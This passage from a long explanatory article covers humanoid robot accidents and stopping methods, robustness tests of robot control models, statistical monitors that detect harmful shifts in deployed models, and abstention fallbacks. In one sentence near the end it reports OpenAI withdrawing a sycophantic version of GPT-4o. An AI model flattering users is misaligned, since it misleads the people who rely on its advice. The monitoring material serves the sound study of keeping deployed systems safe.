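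Prada also repeats that a G1 weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg) and that its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, and wonders what this means for a child's stomach. At the end of a leg 0.6 metres long, 100 newton metres gives a steady push of 100 / 0.6 = 167 newtons, about the weight of 17 kg. A kick can be much harder because the leg is already moving. Suppose that the moving part of the leg weighs 3 kg and hits at 5 metres a second (both numbers are invented). Its energy is:

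½ × 3 × 5² = 37.5 joules

If the body stops the leg within 5 centimetres, the average force is 37.5 / 0.05 = 750 newtons, more than four times the steady push. Limiting the motors' torque is therefore not enough to make a kick safe. The robot also has to move slowly near people.

In a less famous but worse accident in November 2025, a robot at the science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The cause is clearer in this case, because the museum said that the person controlling the robot had misjudged the safe distance and operated it by mistake. A museum official described him as an employee of a technology company who was still in a "training and rehearsal" stage, and the family asked for his training records but did not get them (中国新闻周刊). The family and the museum's operator reached a settlement, according to OECD's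 *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The entry's AI-generated explanation attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", which fits poorly with the museum's admission.

### The robot on the floor in Beijing

The third video comes from the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. A humanoid lay on the exhibition floor and thrashed its arms and legs while staff tried to restrain it. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу* (2026) gives no cause. The article is based on a report by the Chinese portal Cnwest about a visitor's video.

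Other outlets said the robot had lost its connection to the remote control. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* says this "reportedly" happened and shows a post on X that makes the same claim, also with "reportedly". Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* puts the remote failure in its headline and shows a similar post. None of these articles names the maker or quotes anyone who worked on the robot. Several outlets repeating the same unconfirmed claim provide little more evidence than one outlet making it.

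A lost connection would not by itself explain the thrashing either. If a robot balances using its own computer, its designers can program it to stand still when commands stop arriving. If the connection failed, the robot either lacked this fallback or the fallback also failed.

Alternatively, the robot may have fallen first, perhaps because it tripped or a motor or sensor broke. Software trained to balance an upright robot can produce useless movements when the robot lies on its back, because its training covered few such positions. Viewers might also mistake an attempt to stand up for thrashing. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the robot's log showing when it lost the connection, fell and received a command to stop. The video does support the narrower conclusion that the people nearest to the robot could not stop it quickly.

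### Why the videos give no accident rate

中国新闻周刊 reports another accident from February 2026, in which a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path in a Chengdu square and knocked over an elderly spectator. Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because people share videos that are funny or alarming and rarely post the many shows in which nothing happens.

Suppose humanoids give 2 million shows in a year and videos of 20 accidents become famous. If half of all accidents become famous, there were 40 accidents, or one in 50,000 shows. If only one in a hundred does, there were 2,000, or one in 1,000 shows. The 20 videos are consistent with both rates. More videos the next year might only reflect more shows. If the number of shows grew tenfold, as the rental market forecast might suggest, a constant accident rate would produce ten times as many accidents.

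### Why switching off is not a safe state

Most wheeled robots stay upright without power, so they can stop by braking and cutting the power to their motors. A two-legged humanoid balances by using sensors to measure how far it leans and motors to correct the lean many times a second. If somebody cuts the power, the joints usually go limp and the robot falls.

An *inverted pendulum*, a weight on top of a stiff rod that pivots at the floor, gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. For small angles, a lean that starts at θ₀ grows as:

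θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(L / g)

L is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With the weight at 0.7 metres, τ is 0.27 seconds. A lean of 2 degrees becomes 20 degrees in 0.8 seconds, so an operator who takes a second to react is too late to start a recovery. A real robot bends at the knees and hips as it falls, which changes these numbers but doesn't prevent the fall.

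The fall itself can hurt someone. If the centre of mass of a 32 kg robot drops from 0.7 metres to 0.1 metres, the fall releases 32 × 9.81 × 0.6 = 188 joules, five times the energy of the kick in the earlier example. Larger humanoids release more energy because they are heavier and their centre of mass falls further.

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop an industrial machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but depends on the software and motors that may have caused the emergency. There are several workarounds, but each fails in some situations.

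**A controlled crouch** is a category 1 stop. The robot squats or kneels before it cuts the power. If its centre of mass is then at 0.3 metres, the remaining drop releases only 63 joules. But crouching takes time and requires working legs and a correct sense of balance. It could not have helped the Beijing robot, which was already on the floor. A robot that is hitting a table should also stop its arms before it starts to crouch. The Cupertino robot could have frozen its arms at once while its legs kept balancing, which would have protected the tableware without causing a fall.

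**A supported stop** uses something outside the robot, such as a frame or an overhead cable, to hold it up. Laboratories often suspend humanoids during tests. A frame or cable would suit a greeter that stays at one door, and a wheeled base could support one that moves around, but neither approach is much use for a martial arts show.

**A planned fall** is meant to reduce the damage when a robot can't stay upright. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software for the Unitree G1 that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and then moves the robot into a protective posture. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a two-legged robot to fall softly and end in a pose chosen by the user. This research mainly protects the robot's parts. The softest landing for the robot could be on a child, so a robot in a crowd also has to control the direction of its fall. Researchers at Honda studied this in 2009, using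 steps and body movements to turn a falling robot away from a person or object, but there may be no safe direction when spectators are on every side.

**An exclusion distance** keeps people out of reach. A simple estimate is:

distance = (person's speed + robot's speed) × stopping time + robot's reach

Suppose a child runs towards the robot at 2 metres a second, the robot moves towards the child at 0.5 metres a second, and the robot can reach 1.5 metres from where it stands by kicking or falling. All the numbers in this example, including the stopping times, are invented.

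| How the robot stops | Stopping time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor triggers the stop | 0.4 seconds | 2.5 metres |
| An operator presses a button | 2 seconds | 6.5 metres |
| An employee finds the control in a phone app | 20 seconds | 51.5 metres |

The last row means that a phone app can't serve as an emergency stop. Even the distance in the first row would take up a lot of room between restaurant tables. A physical barrier reduces the distance needed by slowing or stopping the child.

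Some businesses already take such precautions. Huang Nan, a pseudonym for a manager at an amusement park, told 中国新闻周刊 that his park has four trained operators and assigns an operator and a safety attendant to every show. They move the crowd back before a robot makes any large movement, and the robots may not make large, fast movements while interacting with children. But he said these measures depend entirely on each business's discipline, and that operators don't know what counts as compliance because the industry has no common standard.

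### Standards for robots that balance

A study group of the engineering society IEEE looked for gaps in the safety rules for humanoid robots and published its findings in 2025. The findings cover how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. Many existing safety rules suit machines that stay upright without power. For humanoids, the group wanted stability measures and repeatable tests, so that a buyer could compare how well two robots withstand a push or a slippery floor.

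The group's concern about interaction was that a human shape leads people to expect human abilities. Spectators may assume that a robot with a face can see whoever stands in front of it, as about half of the children interviewed in Osaka did. The robot in Urumqi faced a crowd of children, but if its routine ran without checking for obstacles, it would have moved the same way whatever was in front of it.

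In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that must keep moving or adjusting to avoid falling. Factories are a sensible place to start because they can train their workers and mark off areas on the floor. Restaurants can't do this with their guests, so even a good industrial standard would leave much of the problem in Cupertino and Urumqi unsolved. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 propose separate measures for public places, including safety assessments, accident reports, common training for operators and standard rental contracts.

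### Learned controllers in a changed scene

The robots in Cupertino and Urumqi apparently performed set routines. Many developers want humanoids to do useful jobs instead, such as clearing a table, and increasingly use *vision-language-action models* for this. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction in words ("put the bowl on the plate") and produces the robot's movements. Engineers train it largely on recorded demonstrations.

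LIBERO, a common test for these models, consists of household tasks for a simulated robot arm. Many recent models succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a model can do well by repeating movements it learned for each scene. For example, if the bowl is always in nearly the same place, a model can appear to recognise bowls when it has only learned to reach for that place.

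*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests robot models by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard test scored as low as 0% on this one. Some still made the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things separately: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position did the most harm. Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm, but further tests showed that this was because the models largely ignored them. A model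 that always puts the bowl on the plate will succeed however "put the bowl on the plate" is reworded, but it will fail if someone asks for the cup instead.

These are covariate shifts, as defined in the first section, because a bowl is still a bowl when the camera moves. More varied training data can therefore help, and *LIBERO-Plus* reports a large improvement after training on such data. This result is weaker evidence that varied data helps with changes the researchers did not think of, such as a diner putting a coat over the robot's camera.

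Both studies tested simulated arms that were fixed to a table and couldn't fall over. Neither measured how a humanoid behaves in a crowd, and their percentages don't apply to the three incidents. Balance also depends on a different kind of software. Engineers often train balance controllers in simulations with randomly varied floors, weights and pushes, so these controllers may cope with a shove much better than a vision-language-action model copes with a moved camera. A humanoid that clears tables would need both kinds of software, and it could keep its balance but still reach for the wrong object.

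### Whether the robot needs legs

The main argument for the human form is that people have built the world for human bodies. Stairs, door handles and shelves suit a machine with legs, hands and human height, so one such machine might do many jobs without changes to the building. Developers can also train it on recordings of people, because human movements are easier to transfer to a body of similar shape. In entertainment, the human shape is the attraction, and diners would probably be less interested in a wheeled box, even one that waved at them.

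Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum cleaner company iRobot, is among the critics. In a 2025 essay he argued that training on videos will not give humanoids human dexterity, because human hands depend heavily on touch and videos do not record it. He also advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. If a robot is twice as tall with the same proportions, it has about eight times the mass, so a small humanoid that falls harmlessly tells us little about a large one. (Brooks also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral observer.)

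Critics can doubt that most jobs involve stairs, even though some do. A restaurant or museum that is accessible to wheelchairs is usually accessible to a robot on wheels, which can have the same arms and face as one with legs and a much simpler way to stop. According to The Daily Beast, the Cupertino robot normally dances, says hello, makes a heart shape, offers high-fives and shakes hands. It doesn't serve food. It could perform its normal routine on wheels, except for some of the dancing. After the incident, staff put it near the front door, where it stands still.

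## Monitoring a deployed system for harmful change

Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, following complaints from nurses. An automatic monitor might have detected the change sooner, depending on which signal it measured.

| Signal | Example | Usual delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' temperatures, camera images | Seconds | A change in the right answers |
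| Outputs | Share of patients with an alert | Seconds | Whether the outputs are correct |
| Requests for help | Robotaxis asking remote staff | Seconds to minutes | Errors the machine doesn't recognise |
| Complaints | Calls from nurses or emergency dispatchers | Minutes to weeks | People who don't notice, or who give up |
| Errors | Predictions compared with what happened | Hours to years | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |

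The delays vary a lot between services. A hospital that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days has to wait 30 days to confirm that a prediction of "no" was correct. If it discharges ten patients a day, another 300 will have gone home by then. Complaints can also arrive before the machine's own signals show a problem. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline about two hours before the cars' requests for confirmation surged.

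Only the last signal directly measures whether the system makes more mistakes, but engineers can use the others to learn early where to look.

### Tests for a change in the inputs

A *two-sample test* compares two sets of data, such as last year's patients and this week's, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. For a single measurement, such as body temperature, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares the share of patients at or below each temperature in the two samples and finds the largest gap. Suppose the largest gap is at 37.5 °C, with 62% of last year's sample and 41% of this week's at or below that temperature. With 100 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above 19 points only about 5% of the time, so this gap of 21 points indicates a shift.

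An image has thousands of pixels, and testing each one separately for a shift works badly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to summarise images before testing them. They altered two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, by adding noise, rotating or enlarging the images, or removing examples of one class. The best summary overall was the set of probabilities that the image classifier gave to the ten possible labels. The table shows how often tests on these probabilities detected a shift.

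| Strength of the shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A busy service can collect 1,000 inputs in minutes, so it would detect most large shifts quickly. But a detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and ran it on photographs from the opposite range. The test for shift correctly detected the change in the images, but the classifier was as accurate as before, so a company that retrained it in response would have wasted money.

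As with the strike at the station, harm can arise while the inputs look the same. In another invented example, a city uses software to decide who qualifies for a housing grant. The council lowers the monthly income limit from €1,200 to €1,000, but nobody updates the software. If the same kinds of people keep applying and 12% of them earn between the two limits, the applications and the share approved look the same as before, but 12% of the decisions are now wrong. No input test can detect this, however many applications it examines.

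Rabanser and colleagues suggested a way to tell whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and a person labels the inputs it classifies as new with the highest confidence. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This method needed one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs.

Later work has tried to do without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor based on disagreement between predictions. It is meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that make a model worse. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. A label-free monitor could not detect the change in the grant example, because only the council's rule changed.

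Another weakness of the 2018 tests is that they examine one batch of data once. Suppose engineers run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day. After 90 days with no real shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. The engineers could lower the false-alarm rate of each daily test, but then they would take longer to notice real shifts.

### A running test of the error rate

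*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitor that tracks a model's errors instead of its inputs, so it ignores harmless shifts. Engineers can check it after every case without raising the false-alarm rate above a chosen limit.

One of the methods they use treats the test as a series of bets. In this simplified version, a hospital or company tolerates an error rate of 5%:

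1. The score starts at 1.
2. After every error, the monitor multiplies the score by 2.9.
3. After every correct decision, it multiplies the score by 0.9.
4. If the score reaches 100, it raises an alarm.

The multipliers come from the formula 1 + λ(z − m), where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, m is the tolerated rate of 0.05, and λ is the size of the bet, here 2. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is:

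0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145 + 0.855 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and the score stays the same on average. If the error rate is below 5%, the expected multiplier is below 1.

This limits false alarms for as long as the monitor runs. Imagine 1,000 such monitors, each watching a system with a 5% error rate and stopping if its score reaches 100. Their average score is expected to stay at 1, so their expected total is 1,000. If more than ten monitors reached 100 on average, their scores alone would exceed that total. Each monitor therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, a result called Ville's inequality.

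If the error rate rises, the score tends to grow. The logarithm of the score grows by an average of p × ln 2.9 + (1 − p) × ln 0.9 per case, where p is the error rate. At a 20% error rate, this is 0.129 per case. The logarithm has to grow by ln 100 = 4.6 to trigger the alarm, which takes roughly 4.6 / 0.129 = 36 cases. At 10%, the growth is only 0.0116 per case, and the alarm takes roughly 400 cases to trigger.

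The size of the bet decides which problems the monitor finds quickly. With λ = 0.5, the multipliers are 1.475 and 0.975:

| Actual error rate | Cases until the alarm, λ = 2 | Cases until the alarm, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | May never come | About 590 |
| 10% | About 400 | About 290 |
| 20% | About 36 | About 80 |

The large bet usually misses error rates between 5% and 9%. In that range the expected multiplier is above 1, but the score usually shrinks because rare runs with many errors raise the average. Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust the bet as results come in, so its size doesn't have to be guessed in advance. Each bet may depend on earlier cases but not on the case it scores.

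### A long good record delays the alarm

The figures in the table assume that the error rate is too high from the start. If the system first handles 1,000 cases with 5% errors, the score typically falls to a tiny fraction of 1. When the error rate then jumps to 20%, the score has to climb back from there, so the alarm takes about 400 cases instead of 36. After years of good performance, the monitor could be too slow to be of much use during a sudden event such as a blackout.

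As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With a fixed bet, this is the same as resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly even after a long good period, but its chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to 1%. Instead, false alarms are guaranteed to be at least 100 cases apart on average, which could mean several a day in a busy service. If engineers raise the alarm level to 10,000, the guaranteed average gap becomes 10,000 cases, and the monitor still needs only about 72 cases to detect an error rate of 20%.

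*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that another monitor of this kind also detects shifts faster when they do more harm. This suits a public service because the slowest alarms are for the smallest increases in errors.

### What the guarantee assumes

The monitor needs the true outcome of every case it scores, but it doesn't have to score every case, so a company can have staff check a random sample. Outcomes can also arrive late, but this delays the alarm. At ten discharges a day, it takes about four days to collect the 36 cases and another 30 to learn whether those patients were readmitted, so about 340 patients will have gone home before the alarm goes off.

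The 1% limit also assumes that each case has at most a 5% chance of an error, given everything that happened before. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) states this condition case by case and allows the error rate to change in any way below the error limit. A system with a 3% error rate in quiet weeks and 8% in busy ones could average 5% or less and still set off the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas have another version that tests the average error rate since the start, but that average changes slowly after a long good period.

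The error measure needs an upper limit, as with right or wrong, or a severity score between 0 and 1. If one mistake could be arbitrarily bad, no number of harmless cases would establish that the average harm is low. Most services could set a maximum severity, but a monitor that counts a wrong platform number and a blocked ambulance as one error each will not detect a shift from the first to the second.

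Finally, the tolerated error rate often comes from a test before deployment, whose result is also uncertain. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 test cases left a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If engineers measured a 5% error rate and would accept an increase of 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when there was strong evidence that the rate was above 12.5%.

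Within these limits, the method separated harmful shifts from harmless ones fairly well. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and fed them to a classifier trained on clean images. Moving the digit within the image looked to a person like the least harmful alteration, but it reduced accuracy the most and was the only one that consistently set off the alarm. In photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

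### When people can check only a few cases

Staff can check perhaps a hundred of a chatbot's answers a day, while another AI model can grade all of them but makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. In an invented example, the AI grader marks 8% of 1,500 answers as wrong. Staff check 100 other answers and find 12% wrong, while the grader marks only 7% of those same answers as wrong. The grader therefore misses about 5 points, and the corrected estimate is:

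8% + (12% − 7%) = 13%

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the grader is poor. A better grader makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner.

In their image test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise and gave the monitor one true label and 15 machine-made labels at each step. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. This monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

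In another test, a monitored small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its errors crossed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500 with the grader's help and 530 without it. With the strongest of five graders, the alarm came at about step 450.

The delay was 20% shorter in the first test and 12% shorter in the second, which are useful but modest gains. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a service that wanted a 1% chance would wait longer for an alarm. Having a few true labels rather than none made a larger difference, so a company with a small budget should probably pay for some human checks before it buys a better grader.

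### When the system changes the outcomes

The running test takes the recorded outcomes as true, but patrols affect crime records, and treatment affects what happens to patients.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk by arranging an appointment five days after discharge. If that care prevents a readmission, the correct warning looks like a mistake, as in the first section.

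Suppose 40% of flagged patients would return if they got no appointment, and an appointment halves that risk. Once every flagged patient gets an appointment, 20% return, so the engineers set the monitor's expected return rate to 20%.

A year later, the model has become worse at picking patients, and those it flags would have only a 27% risk without an appointment. Because of a staff shortage, half of them don't get one. The observed rate is 0.5 × 27% + 0.5 × 13.5% ≈ 20%. Both problems leave patients worse off, but the first lowers the observed rate and the second raises it, so the monitor shows no change.

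Feng and colleagues list other ways the outcomes can mislead. The model may look worse because doctors consult it only about difficult patients, or better because a hospital readmits someone from its emergency department partly because the model rated that person high-risk. A similar problem has long affected diagnostic tests. Doctors may order a biopsy only for patients whose first test was positive, so they never find out how many of the others were ill.

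### Recording what staff did

An easy partial remedy is to record each prediction with the action that followed, so that analysts can compare treated and untreated patients. They can't rely on the untreated patients alone, because staff tend not to treat those who seem safest.

Suppose the model flags 50 frail patients and 50 sturdier ones. Without appointments, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the sturdier ones would return, or 40% overall. Staff arrange appointments for 45 of the frail patients and 25 of the sturdier ones. Among the patients without appointments, 3 of the 5 frail ones and 5 of the 25 sturdier ones return. That is 8 out of 30, or 27%, well below the 40% of all flagged patients who would return if none had appointments.

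Analysts can correct this with the same kind of weighting that Ensign and colleagues proposed for patrol data. One in ten frail patients went without an appointment, so each counts ten times. One in two of the others did, so each counts twice:

(3 × 10 + 5 × 2) / 100 = 40%

This method uses data the hospital already has and withholds nothing from anyone. But the answer here depends heavily on five frail patients, and the method fails if staff treat all 50, just as it fails for areas without patrols. It also fails if doctors act on something the records leave out, such as how confused a patient seemed. Staff also have to record what they did, even on the busiest nights.

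### Random checks and comparison groups

Random checks solve most of the problem when people can establish the right answer without relying on the system. A clerk can listen to 50 randomly chosen recordings of the station robot each day, whether or not a traveller complained. This takes some working time and reduces travellers' privacy. Police can check their forecasts in a similar way by occasionally patrolling a randomly chosen area, but this takes officers away from places where residents may want them more.

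Nobody can check what would have happened to a treated patient, so the hospital needs some patients who get the usual care without the model. It can collect such data in several ways:

- Before introducing an alarm, it can run the model silently for a few months, calculating scores without showing them to staff.
- It can introduce the alarm ward by ward in random order, so that the later wards serve as a comparison for the earlier ones.
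- Once the alarm is in use, it can hide the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients, who still receive all other care.

The first two methods don't harm anyone who would otherwise certainly have had the alarm sooner, but their data become outdated. The third keeps the data current. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a similar method for any system whose predictions may affect outcomes. After every so many cases, the method sets aside a batch to test whether the predictions affect outcomes, because this can change over time.

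The harm from hiding alerts depends on how well the alarm works, which the hospital is trying to find out. Suppose that 12% of a group of patients develop sepsis without the alarm and 10% with it. If the hospital hides the alerts for 500 patients, about ten extra people develop sepsis, but 500 patients are too few to detect the 2-point difference reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs about 2,200 patients without alerts, even if the group with alerts is far larger. That means about 44 extra cases of sepsis.

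Few ethics committees would accept this for an alarm already shown to save lives. It is much easier to defend when the alarm may do nothing, as with the first Epic model, because a useless alarm takes up nurses' time and patients lose nothing without it. Hospitals could instead hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, but they would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

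A system can also affect patients in the comparison group. A nurse who has learned from the alarm to look for early signs of sepsis will also look for them in patients without alerts, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires many more patients.

### Failure detectors for robots

A hospital can wait a few days for an alarm, but a robot arm that is about to drop a glass can't. For robots with learned controllers, such as the vision-language-action models in the previous section, a runtime monitor has to judge each attempt while it is happening and before it knows the outcome. It can use several clues:

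- The camera image looks unlike those in the training data.
- The controller, asked several times what to do next, proposes very different movements.
- The controller's internal activity resembles that of earlier attempts that failed.
- The task has taken much longer than usual, or the robot keeps repeating a movement.

None of these methods catches every failure. A controller that has learned to reach for a fixed place will still reach there confidently and consistently when the bowl has moved, so comparing its proposals won't reveal the error.

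Engineers usually describe a detector by its *detection rate*, the share of failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of successful attempts it flags. Both can sound better than they are in use. Suppose that a restaurant robot makes 1,000 attempts a day to clear a plate, and 20 of them fail:

| Setting of the detector | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
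|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Strict: 60% detection, 1% false alarms | 12 | about 10 | 55% |

These rates are invented. With the sensitive setting, staff would go to the robot 67 times a day, mostly for false alarms. With the strict setting, they would go 22 times and miss eight failures. The better setting depends on how much harm a failure can do. Missing some failures may be acceptable if they only break plates, but a restaurant should accept many false alarms to prevent a burn.

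How early a detector warns matters as much as its detection rate. A detector that recognises a failure only after the plate hits the floor is useful for counting errors but not for preventing them. For the falling humanoid in the previous section, a warning even one second after it starts to lean is too late to start a recovery.

Engineers often replay successful attempts and set the threshold so that, say, only 5% of them would have caused an alarm. That rate holds only while the robot's surroundings resemble those in the recordings. In a redecorated restaurant the detector might flag nearly everything, so it needs monitoring too. The running error test could do this by comparing the detector's output with what staff find. Zhang and colleagues' experiments covered images, question answering and telecommunications, and they name robotics as a direction for future work.

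### Failures across a fleet

A monitor on each machine can miss a failure that affects all of them. In the queue model of the San Francisco blackout, each robotaxi requested help once every 40 minutes of driving, which would hardly look alarming for a single car. But the company received 20 requests a minute, up from one every two minutes.

A simple fleet-wide rule would raise an alarm at 15 requests within ten minutes, three times the ordinary number. If requests were independent, this would cause a false alarm about once a month. In the blackout, the fleet would reach 15 requests in 45 seconds. One broken traffic light can stop several cars, so real requests come in clusters and false alarms would be more frequent. The company could reduce them by also checking how many different places the requests come from.

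The running error test can overcount errors in a fleet. Five errors in a row raise its score from 1 to 2.9⁵ = 205, which is enough for an alarm. If five station robots give the same wrong answer about one cancelled train, the test counts one event as five separate pieces of evidence, and its 1% limit no longer holds. Engineers could instead count all answers about one event as one case, but then even a failure of all 100 robots would multiply the score by only 2.9.

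The running test detects a rise in the average error rate, while the fleet monitor detects when more machines have failed at once than people can deal with. In the first section's example, the railway had five spare attendants for 100 robots. It should raise an alarm when six robots have failed at once, even if the average error rate for the year is very low.

### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people get so many false or unimportant alarms that they start to ignore them all. It may be one reason staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts. Engineers who receive alarms about models are just as susceptible.

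Monitoring more things produces more false alarms. Suppose a company tests 50 services for 20 groups of users each, and each of the 1,000 tests has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The company should expect up to ten false alarms. If there are ten, and the tests also detect five real problems, two thirds of the alarms are false. The company can keep the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at 1% by raising the alarm level from 100 to 100,000, but detecting an error rate of 20% then requires about 90 cases instead of 36. A small group of users might take months to produce that many.

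Timans and colleagues face the same problem when they monitor many settings of one model at once, such as different alert thresholds. Their false-alarm limit applies to each setting over time but not to all settings together. If only some thresholds fail their tests, the hospital may still be able to switch to one that passes, but if all of them fail, the model itself probably needs work.

Feng and colleagues compare three things a hospital could test for: the model's average accuracy, its accuracy in chosen groups of patients, and whether it is overconfident about any patients. Average accuracy is the easiest to explain but can hide harm to a minority of patients. The overconfidence test is the most sensitive, but it may raise an alarm about a very small group or about a flaw the model had from the beginning. Staff have more reason to take an alarm seriously if it includes the affected group,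 the size of the change and a few example cases.

### Whether monitoring has prevented harm

The evidence that these monitors work comes from simulations and standard data sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas, Rabanser and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all created the shifts themselves, so they knew when each one began. This is a good way to measure how quickly a monitor reacts, but it can't show whether monitoring protects people, because nobody in these experiments could be harmed.

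In the real services described so far, people such as nurses and dispatchers noticed most of the problems. Michigan's pause relieved its nurses, but published accounts don't establish whether patients did better or worse without the alerts. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its release. This must have kept many users from receiving its advice, though nobody has measured how much harm that prevented.

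Planned monitoring came closest to succeeding when Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm of 18 November 2026. Some cars still got stuck, but more would probably have been stranded with the whole fleet on the road. However, the company was watching the forecast for a danger it already knew about, which is easier than noticing an unknown one.

Researchers could learn more by running a monitor on the 24 hospitals' old records to see on which day in early 2020 it would have raised an alarm, and how often it would have done so in the quiet months before. Testing whether earlier alarms help patients would require a trial in which some hospitals used the monitor and others did not, with deaths and missed infections counted in both groups. Large shifts are rare, so such a trial might run for years without one, but it could still measure the burden of false alarms, which hospitals would face every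 month.

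## Fallback modes and limited service

When a monitor correctly warns that a system is receiving data unlike anything it was built on, someone still has to decide what the system does next. *TrustMix* (2026) points out that even a perfect warning signal doesn't determine what a model should predict instead. It describes a way to make a trained model more cautious with unfamiliar inputs. Users choose a fallback prediction in advance, and the model's outputs move towards it as the inputs get further from the training data. For example, a sepsis alarm's predictions could move towards the hospital's average sepsis rate. In April 2020, though, an average from 2019 would also have been out of date.

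Most fallbacks change what a system does rather than what it predicts. They range from handing over single cases to suspending the whole service.

### Handing over doubtful cases

Abstention keeps the most function, because the system continues to decide every case it is sure about. To use it, engineers need a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer from the station robot costs 1, in whatever unit the railway prefers, and handing a question to a clerk costs 0.2. If the robot is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. A handover is cheaper when 1 − p is more than 0.2, so the robot should hand over every question on which its confidence is below 80%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1970. In general, with a handover cost c and an error cost e, the robot should hand over if:

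p < 1 − c / e

An error that makes somebody miss the last train might have a penalty of 5, which raises the threshold to 96%. Wrong directions to the toilets might have a penalty of 0.1, which is less than the penalty for a handover, so the robot should always answer questions about where the toilets are.

On an ordinary day, 5% of the robot's 1,000 questions fall below the 80% threshold, so the clerks get 50 questions. During a strike, the share rises to 50% and the clerks get 500. At two minutes each, their work increases from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours.

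The 80% threshold was right only because a handover carried a loss of 0.2. If a long queue raises that loss to 0.5, the threshold falls to 50%, and the robot should answer questions it would normally have passed on. The railway then accepts more wrong answers on the day when travellers most need correct information, because the alternative is an hour in a queue. It can limit the harm by having clerks first take the questions where a wrong answer would be most serious.

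The rule also fails if the robot's confidence is wrong. Suppose that for trains cancelled by the strike, the robot reports 90% confidence but is right 40% of the time. Each answer then carries an average penalty of 0.6, three times that of an ordinary handover, yet the robot never hands over. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that research on abstention usually assumes that new data resemble the training data. Its own methods did better than earlier ones on images and text with covariate shift. In a strike, the right answers to the same questions also change, so that result doesn't apply.

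### Who gets the wrong answers and who gets the queue

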